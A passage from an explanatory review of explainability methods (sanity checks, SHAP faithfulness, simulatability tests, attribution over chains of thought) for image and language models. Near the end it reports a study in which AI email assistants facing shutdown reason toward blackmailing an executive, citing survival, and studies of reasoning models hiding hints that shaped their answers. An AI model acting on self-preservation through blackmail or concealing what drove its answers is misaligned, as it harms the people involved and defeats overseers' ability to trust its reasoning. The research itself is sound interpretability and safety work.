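An easier check is whether the scores depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took trained image networks, replaced their weights (the numbers a network learns in training) with random ones, and computed the explanations again. An explanation that stays the same cannot be showing what the network learned. They randomised the layers cumulatively from the output to the input, and also one at a time. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

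Plain gradients passed both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while computing the gradient, barely changed when the weights were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects in a picture without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

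Passing the randomisation test proves little, because an attribution made of random numbers also passes. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that a common measure of image similarity has its lowest expected value when two maps are statistically unrelated, which favours noisy methods. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods on the randomisation test but clearly better at predicting what happened when they covered parts of the image.

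A faithful method can also appear to fail. Suppose a network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is its lower layers and g its upper layers. If φ does not respond to some part of the image, neither does the whole network, whatever g's weights are. A faithful explanation should give that part a score of zero both before and after randomising g, which keeps the two maps similar. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that Guided Backpropagation passed.

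Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions. One averages the scores over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises from the input upwards. This reduced the largest gap between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

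(H with random weights − H with trained weights) / H with trained weights

H is the entropy of the scores, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over the range of values. Random scores should be equally complex in both cases and get about zero, so they no longer rank highest.

The result can still depend on the measure of similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on an image model with built-in explanations, the maps from the trained and randomised models had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but their top-ranked tenths of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the older test on image models, but only to complement other evidence.

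SHAP and leave-one-out should pass this check easily on a language model, since an untrained model responds very differently from a trained one when text is removed. The check is more useful for methods that score text through a surrogate or without running the model. For instance, Rezaee and colleagues' word-overlap baseline would give the same scores whatever the model's weights.

Randomised models are also a useful comparison when studying a language model's internal state. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses this state as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers have a language model describe the text that activates each feature, then score how well the description predicts which tokens activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025)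 compared trained and randomised models from a family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models, even though features in the randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A good score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

### Comparing scores with interventions in GPT-2

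An experimenter can also change a model's internal state directly and compare the effects with the attribution scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters:

1. They ran GPT-2 on single-sentence film reviews and used a sparse autoencoder to express its state at the last token, in one middle layer, as 32,768 features.
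2. They trained two classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from these features. A linear one reached 76.1% accuracy, and a small neural network that used only 116 of the features reached 73.5%.
3. They attributed the classifiers' outputs to the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's distance from its average.
4. They increased each of the 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

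With the neural network, the rank correlations between the methods were 0.42 for SHAP and gradient × input, 0.62 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.80 for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. The correlations with the measured effects were much lower:

| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |
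| SHAP, neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural network | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient × input, neural network | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only four results (0.256, 0.279, 0.278 and 0.410) remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment on ten random selections of 20 features, no result remained significant after the correction.

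These figures are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear. The SHAP scores explain the classifiers, but the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. A classifier can predict sentiment from a feature that GPT-2 does not use when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful". SHAP could then be right about the classifier but fail to predict the effect on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because researchers use such scores to make claims about the language model. Testing SHAP's own accuracy would require measuring the classifier's output after each change, or computing Shapley values for GPT-2's preference between the two words.

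The near-zero correlations with direction also have a simpler explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 reviews. For the linear classifier, this average is

wⱼ × (x̄ⱼ − μⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight, x̄ⱼ is its average activity in those reviews, and μⱼ is its average in the 100 reviews that served as the baseline. Both sets come from a random split of the same data, so x̄ⱼ and μⱼ differ only by sampling error, and the sign of the result is close to a coin flip. SHAP has the same problem with the neural network, because swapping a review with a baseline review reverses the sign of the score. Such averages could not have predicted direction even if every individual score had been perfect. The classifier's weights avoid the problem, which may be why they reached 0.410.

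Scores for individual reviews also avoid this problem. Within each review, the correlation between the active features' SHAP scores and the direction of the effect of removing them averaged 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the neural network. These correlations are still weak, but they are a fairer estimate than the figures in the table.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that had a known effect on sentiment, either deleting a sentence's only sentiment word or adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. They then tested whether SHAP ranked the features whose activity had changed above randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks higher, so guessing scores 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions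 but only 0.520 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect.

The averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 0.792 on insertions, so that result is less impressive than it looks. All the added clauses had the same form, so they may have activated features that rank highly for most reviews. The failure on deletions resembles the trouble image methods had with missing watermarks. Both results come from small models of older designs, and Xie and Al-Moubayed studied only one task and one layer, so the size of the gap may be quite different in current systems.

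### What agreement between methods is worth

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for measuring causal effects. Their data support this conclusion, despite being a poor test of SHAP. With the linear classifier, the three methods agreed perfectly because they reduce to the same formula. This agreement confirmed that the code was correct but gave no evidence that the classifier relied on the same features as GPT-2. With the neural network, all three methods still compared the same reviews with the same baseline, so shared sampling error may explain some of their agreement.

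*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable setting for the amount of disagreement. When explanation methods agree on such a model, their agreement is partly a result of its training objective.

Without such training, disagreement is common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. Bastings and colleagues show an example in which methods applied to the same BERT model disagree about the word "eastwood" in a film review. One method gives it the highest score, two give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gives it a middling score. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with good reviews could find evidence for or against this,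 depending on the method.

When two attribution methods are used to answer the same question, one can be worse than the other. For finding planted tokens in BERT, the length of the gradient was a good choice and its mean was a bad one. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. Their argument does apply to leave-one-out and the Shapley value, which measure different things.

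Agreement between methods is therefore the strongest evidence when the methods could have failed in different ways. If two methods both replace words with a mask, their agreement doesn't rule out a distortion caused by the mask. But if the answer changes both when a sentence is deleted and when it is rewritten to state a different fact, the change is less likely to come from a quirk of either procedure. When methods disagree about a particular part, it is usually easy to test that part directly. For example, the developer could replace "eastwood" with other names across a sample of reviews and count how often the predicted sentiment changes.

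## Testing whether an explanation helps predict behaviour

Replacing "eastwood" with other names tests a claim about one word. Similar edits can test a whole explanation by showing whether it helps someone predict how the model will respond to each edited input, called a counterfactual. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for these predictions its counterfactual simulatability.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to explanations that language models give for their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. Yet it answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. The explanation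 was sensible, but anyone who used it to predict the second answer would have been wrong.

Chen and colleagues asked people to infer the model's answers to related questions from each explanation, and to skip any question for which the explanation implied no answer. They then calculated

precision = correct inferences / questions for which people could infer an answer

On yes/no questions that required several facts, precision was between 77% and 84%, depending on the model and the type of explanation. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how convincing people found the explanation. Different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.388, so noise in the ratings doesn't account for the near-zero correlation.

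Precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, because a reader might have guessed the same answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the improvement over a predictor who has not seen the explanation. The full procedure is:

1. Record the model's output for one input.
2. Write several edits to the input, preferably before anyone sees the explanation.
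3. Ask a predictor what the model will do after each edit, without showing the explanation.
4. Ask again with the explanation, using a fresh predictor if the earlier answers could influence the new ones.
5. Run the edits, several times each if the model samples its answers.
6. Compare the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation.

The predictor can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's inferences matched those of people about as well as people's inferences matched each other. Repeating step 4 with a random explanation of the same length also helps, since any extra text might change the predictions.

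### A test of SHAP-based explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran this kind of test on attributions from MExGen, using its limited version of SHAP. A small language model answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and MExGen found the sentence that contributed most. Another model then predicted the small model's answer to a different question about the same passage. These are the changes, in percentage points, in how often it predicted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer exactly:

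| Explanation | GPT-5-mini predicts | DeepSeek-R1 predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 |
| Random sentence | +4.5 | not reported |
| Top-ranked word | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Top-ranked text, rewritten by a model | +1.7 | +0.6 |

The top-ranked sentence helped the predictor more than a random one, but this may have little to do with how Llama used it. The predictor's prompts left out the passage, so quoting a sentence supplied facts the predictor otherwise lacked. A sentence that answers one question is also more likely than a random sentence to bear on a similar question. Showing the passage in both conditions would solve this, because the explanation would then add only information about which sentence mattered.

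The edits also changed the question, but an attribution describes what happens when parts of the passage are missing. In a closer test, researchers would remove or rewrite sentences in the passage and ask participants to predict the model's new answer to the original question.

### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

Good test cases are hard to collect, because nobody usually knows why a model behaved as it did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the search with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

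1. The model under study gives 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting another 30 responses for each edit.
4. A judge model rates how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

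Karvonen and colleagues label the test items using the measured effects of the edits, because the agent's explanation may miss a cause. Each item claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out the claims in between makes it less likely that chance decides the label. The false claims are not easy to spot, since each one describes an edit that the agent selected as worth trying.

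In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma treated max as the upper limit and gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

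The agent also replaced one name at a time, which gives enough information to calculate Shapley values:

| Original names kept | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Both | 87% |
| Only "max" | 7% |
| Only "min" | 17% |
| Neither | 3% |

The Shapley values are 37 points for "max" and 47 for "min", though both are approximate because the replacement names varied slightly between edits. A reader who subtracts 37 from 87 will expect an error rate of 50% after replacing only "max", but the measured rate was 17%. The leave-one-out scores of 70 and 80 points match the effects of replacing each name alone, but their total of 150 does not predict the effect of replacing both. The interaction score of 66 points explains the difference, since most of the effect requires both original names. An attribution can therefore be correct and still lead to bad predictions if the reader doesn't know which edits it describes.

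### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The first, an activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, writes a description of an activation. The third is a sparse autoencoder with written descriptions of its features.

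A predictor agent read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could also query one of the tools up to five times. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the AUROC for telling true claims from false ones was:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
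| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions of any of the three agents. The tools didn't help Opus predict a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues had helped develop two of the three tools, so they had no incentive to find this result.

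With Opus, the tools changed some answers, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. This shift improved accuracy on false claims but reduced it on true ones. The tools' outputs mostly described the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge model found outputs explicitly stating that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims.

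Karvonen and colleagues did not test SHAP, so none of this is evidence for or against it. They excluded every method that edits the prompt or changes activations, because using one could mean running the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. SHAP edits the prompt, so this rule would exclude it. A fair test could give one predictor the SHAP scores and another the raw results of the same model runs, then ask both to predict how the model responds to new kinds of edit, such as rewrites instead of deletions. If the predictor with the raw results did just as well, the scores would add nothing beyond convenience.

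Karvonen and colleagues accept that predicting the effects of these edits has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They treat it as practice for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but did not say so. The behaviours in CHIVE all have causes that prompt edits can reveal, so success or failure on them may not carry over to those harder questions.

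Explanations can also make predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations were specific and confident, but often wrong. They helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which predicted better from the conversation alone.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value and 3,735 decisions

People often want an explanation to help them make a decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Shapley values improve decisions about risk. The 37 participants, only five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on subjects including credit, maternal health and card fraud. The models were logistic regression and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, so the results are not direct evidence about language models.

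Participants saw a model's risk score with either a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values or, in the control condition, no explanation. They decided whether the case was risky and reported their confidence. If they had seen an explanation, they also said whether it was clear. The eight variants of the explanation differed in what replaced a removed feature. The figures below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to having no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

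| Replacement for removed features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from random cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately from random cases | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
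| Values from an edited case with a target prediction (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with chosen model outputs (filtered) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the variant with the highest accuracy, the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a useful improvement is still possible.

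Three variants raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations consistently increased confidence. This slightly overstates the result, because for four of the eight variants the increase could easily be due to chance. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but showing it directly would require evidence that people followed the model's mistakes more often.

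The standard metrics were a poor guide to what participants found clear. The variant that replaces features with zero did best on a deletion test, and the filtered variant did best on the matching test that adds features back. Participants rated these two variants the most confusing of the eight. Across individual cases, none of the metrics Oliveira e Silva and colleagues examined was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

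The use of a neural network to estimate the Shapley values quickly may also have affected the results. The network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 90% of the time for the zero variant, but only 63% for the conditional variant and 53% for the counterfactual one. The conditional and counterfactual explanations raised participants' confidence most, even though they often put the wrong feature first by their own definitions of the Shapley value.

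This study measured whether participants judged the cases correctly, which is different from whether they could predict the model's output. Someone could learn how a model responds to income and still be no better at predicting whether an applicant will repay. An explanation meant to help people audit the model should therefore be tested on how well they predict its output, while one meant to help them approve loans should be tested on their decisions.

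### Why ratings of faithfulness measure plausibility

In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FeatureSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for meaningful parts of a programming prompt, such as a requirement or a code statement. They asked 37 people from their academic network, about 70% of them master's or doctoral students, to rate six explanations chosen by length rather than apparent quality. To measure "faithfulness", they asked whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important to the model's output. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for five of the explanations and 3 for the other.

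These ratings measure plausibility. Participants never saw what the model wrote when parts of the prompt were removed, so they could judge only which parts ought to matter. For example, changing the parameter names almost eliminated Gemma's mistake about randomNum. But many programmers would expect an explanation of the stated range to highlight the arithmetic, and might give a low rating to one that highlighted the names.

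Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment relies on perception rather than ground truth. A small change would make their survey much more informative. They could show the highlights to only half of the participants, ask all of them to predict what the model would write without a certain part of the prompt, and then run the model to check their predictions.

They also ran a test that did not depend on anyone's opinion. They inserted a piece of another prompt, kept only the cases in which the output was identical, and checked that the inserted text scored close to zero. FeatureSHAP gave it an average of 0.009 to 0.035, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.146 to 0.190 for random scores. But GPT-5-mini, which assigned scores only by reading the prompt and the output, averaged 0.014 to 0.031. Text that doesn't belong is easy to recognise, so a method can do well on this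 test without running the model it is explaining.

### Prediction without a mechanism

An explanation can help people predict a model without describing how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that did this by highlighting punctuation whenever the model was wrong. Hong and Roth found a real example when they gave their predictor one model's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict another model. Llama's reasoning improved exact predictions by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for two other models. The reasoning could not have been a record of how those other models reached their answers, so most of its value must have come from the information it gave about the passage and the task.

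An explanation can also be faithful without helping people predict behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's weights are a perfectly faithful description of it, but no person could use them to predict its answers.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A programmer who wants Gemma to stop misreading the function only needs to know that renaming the parameters works. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation in this limited sense, as a claim about behaviour that one can test with edits rather than a description of the model's internal computation.

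The missing mechanism becomes a problem when new inputs differ from the ones in the test. The lender's model described earlier reads the salary from the payslip and ignores the same figure on the bank statement. If every edit changes the salary on both documents, someone who believes that the model uses the bank statement will predict its decisions perfectly, but will go wrong on the first application in which the two figures differ. A prediction test should therefore include edits for which rival explanations lead to different predictions, such as changing the salary on only one document.

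Two models could respond the same way to every edit for different internal reasons, so accurate predictions can't establish how a model reasoned. But if an explanation clearly implies that an edit will change the answer, and repeated runs show that it doesn't, the explanation is wrong about the model's behaviour, whatever the mechanism.

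## What attribution can show about a model's reasoning

Suppose two loan models each read three payslips and approve the applicant if at least two show a salary above €2,000. One model counts the salaries above the limit. The other sorts the three salaries and checks whether the middle one is above the limit. The two procedures always lead to the same decision, even when an analyst removes payslips by setting their salaries to zero. The models therefore have the same value function over all eight coalitions of payslips. For an applicant with three salaries above the limit, each payslip has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a leave-one-out score of 0 in both models. The analyst cannot distinguish the models by editing the payslips in other ways either.

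Sundararajan and colleagues made this a requirement when they designed Integrated Gradients: two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. That is sensible for a measure of how an output depends on inputs, but it rules out using the scores to identify a procedure. Three questions about an answer therefore need separate evidence:

- Which inputs did it depend on? The analyst removes or edits parts of the prompt.
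- Which written steps did it depend on? Many models write out their reasoning, a chain of thought, before they answer. The analyst changes a step and lets the model continue.
- What computation produced it? The analyst has to measure or change the model's internal state, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did with GPT-2.

Either loan model could write "I counted the payslips above the limit" without its decision depending on that sentence. Sun likewise treats highlighted inputs, models' own explanations and chains of thought as separate forms of explanation, and argues that no single metric is enough to evaluate them.

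### SHAP and models' own accounts

A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations come from introspection, because a model generates them like any other text, without information about how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Several groups have tested whether self-explanations match attribution scores.

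*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to language models reading financial tables. It used four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets, which covered 7,027 Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, 79,206 loan applications, and 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong whose licences might lapse. Each model read one table row at a time as text and wrote a probability. The study computed SHAP values for 250 rows per dataset. It classed a numeric field as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise with the field's value (a correlation above 0.1), negative if they tended to fall (below −0.1), and neutral otherwise.

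They then gave the model only the name of each field and asked whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. In a second version, the model also had to give a short reason. These are the average rates of agreement with SHAP across the datasets:

| Model | Direction only | Direction and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
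| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Random guesses would agree about 33% of the time. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models are poorly aware of how they make predictions. They also say that asking for a reason consistently improved agreement with SHAP, but the comparison covers only 47 fields, and Llama agreed on 21 of them whether or not it was asked for a reason.

The wording of the question may account for some of the disagreement. A "positive impact on the classification task" could mean that a field raises the predicted probability or that it helps the model classify correctly. A model that took the second meaning would answer "positive" for any useful field, even one that lowers the risk of bankruptcy. The question was also about each field in general, so the answers did not explain particular decisions. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on everyday associations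 of words such as "profit", and suggest replacing the field names with neutral labels to reduce this. The models were also weak predictors, with average AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64.

A model can also match SHAP by copying it. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank the fields behind the predictions of separate credit-risk models. The language models almost always listed the correct top fields when the prompt included the reference ranking, but agreement was generally low without it. Geng and colleagues recommend using language models to put an existing attribution into words, but not to replace it.

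### Attributing the explanation as well as the answer

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, proposed a closer comparison, CC-SHAP, which checks whether the same parts of the prompt matter for a model's answer and for its explanation:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of each prompt token for the answer.
2. Divide each value by the sum of their absolute sizes, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|, to put the answer and the explanation on the same scale.
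3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and −1 if they are exact opposites.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on five tasks, using 100 examples per task. When the models judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answer afterwards, the average scores were between −0.11 and 0.18, so the tokens that mattered for the answers were almost unrelated to those that mattered for the explanations. Chat models mostly scored higher than the base models they came from, and size made no clear difference. However, Parcalabescu and Frank sampled only about twice as many coalitions as there were tokens, and random errors in the Shapley values could also pull the scores towards zero.

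CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up by using LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients instead. Its Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank contains over 85,000 answers that two Llama models gave to multiple-choice questions, along with 428,000 explanations. The paper compared the lists of scores by rank correlation as well as cosine similarity, which can give very different results. If a payslip and a letter score 0.40 and 0.30 for the answer but 0.30 and 0.40 for the explanation, the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the rank correlation is −1.

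On commonsense questions, the larger model's mean rank correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. Correct and incorrect answers had similar scores. Admoni and colleagues then sampled five explanations for each answer and used the scores to train the model to prefer the explanation whose attribution best matched the answer's over the one whose attribution matched worst. With LIME, this raised the larger model's mean correlation on the commonsense questions from 0.182 to 0.206.

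The gains largely disappeared when Admoni and colleagues measured them with a different attribution method. LIME and Integrated Gradients picked the same explanation as most consistent only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The researchers describe this as moderate agreement, but random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures.

Even perfect agreement would not prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose the loan model that sorts the salaries generates the explanation that it counted the payslips above the limit. If all three payslips matter equally to both the decision and the explanation, the consistency score is 1 even though the model did no counting. The agreement does not validate the attribution method either, since any flaw in the method could affect both sets of scores. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that consistency is not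 sufficient for faithfulness but consider it necessary.

"Necessary" seems too strong. A model might approve an application and truthfully explain that it ignored an unsigned letter. Deleting the letter would change the explanation but not the decision, so this faithful explanation could get a low score.

To find out whether a measure tracks faithfulness, researchers need cases where they know which explanation is faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes how to create them by editing models. Researchers can then test a measure by counting how often it scores the faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one.

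### Reasoning steps as players

An analyst can also treat the sentences in a chain of thought as the players. The value function could then be the probability the model gives the answer after reading only the sentences in a coalition. Deleting a sentence is a poor way to remove its contribution, because later sentences build on earlier ones. If the analyst deletes the sentence that calculates a total but keeps the sentences that use it, the model can still read the total. A random selection of sentences may also be unlike anything the model would write.

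Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by having the model rewrite everything from a given sentence onward:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence, and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence, and do the same.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations that start with a sentence of a different meaning.
4. Compare how often each answer occurs in the two sets.

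They make the comparison with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it. Then D = 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. A value of 0 means that the sentence made no difference. The score does not show whether the sentence helped or hurt.

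Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to ten hard mathematics problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered earlier steps had more influence than sentences in which it recalled facts or did calculations. When they tried an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, the calculations ranked highest.

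A problem about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has shows why the two methods differ. The model first calculated 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits, overlooking that the leading digit needs only three. In its 13th sentence, it set out to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately after that sentence missed the effect because the model had not yet done the conversion.

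Resampling on a second, smaller model gave similar results by sentence type. Two attention-based methods also agreed somewhat with resampling, with average correlations of about 0.2. These results come from only ten problems. Resampling also takes a lot of compute, since an average solution had 144 sentences and scoring all of them takes about 14,000 continuations. The scores measure how each sentence affected the rest of the text and the answer, but not what the model computed internally while writing that sentence.

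### When the model restores a missing step

After an analyst removes a sentence, the model may state the same idea again a few sentences later. Suppose that 90% of continuations are correct if they contain the idea and 10% are correct if they don't. If the model restores the idea in 80% of continuations, its accuracy after the removal is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. Removing the sentence once therefore lowers accuracy by 16 points, while keeping the idea out entirely could lower it by 80. This resembles the prompt that states a fact twice, except that here the model writes the second copy itself.

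*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures how persistent an idea is and how much it matters. The researchers resample until the idea stops coming back, and call the number of rounds its resilience. They then calculate its effect using only the continuations in which it never returns.

Macar and colleagues tried this on four models in a scenario where an AI email assistant discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They examined reasoning that ended in blackmail. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the outcome, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. The researchers suggest that the survival statements were rationalisations rather than causes, but acknowledge that a model's internal state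 may not match what it writes, so a motive could remain after the sentence is gone.

The result for the planning sentences is harder to interpret because continuations that never contain a plan for blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, whatever the original sentence did. Selecting continuations by what happens later mixes the effect of the sentence with the effect of the selection. Ordinary resampling has less of this problem because it selects only on the first new sentence, but it gave all sentence types fairly similar scores.

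The source of the replacement text also matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains of thought had little effect on the rate of blackmail. When the model had generated the sentence at that point in the text, the rate fell much further, in some cases to zero. A handwritten edit may have no effect only because it does not fit the surrounding text, so such a result is weak evidence that the written reasoning is irrelevant.

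### What written reasoning leaves out

Resampling can score only what the model wrote down, and models often leave out something that influenced their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often this happens in 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, using six kinds of hints. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of them, depending on the model. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate was 53.9%.

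In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints at a rate of 25% and DeepSeek-R1 at 39%. Comparisons between studies are rough because researchers have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. The gap between reasoning and final answers was even larger, with a keyword search finding acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised, though final answers may also omit the hint just because they are short.

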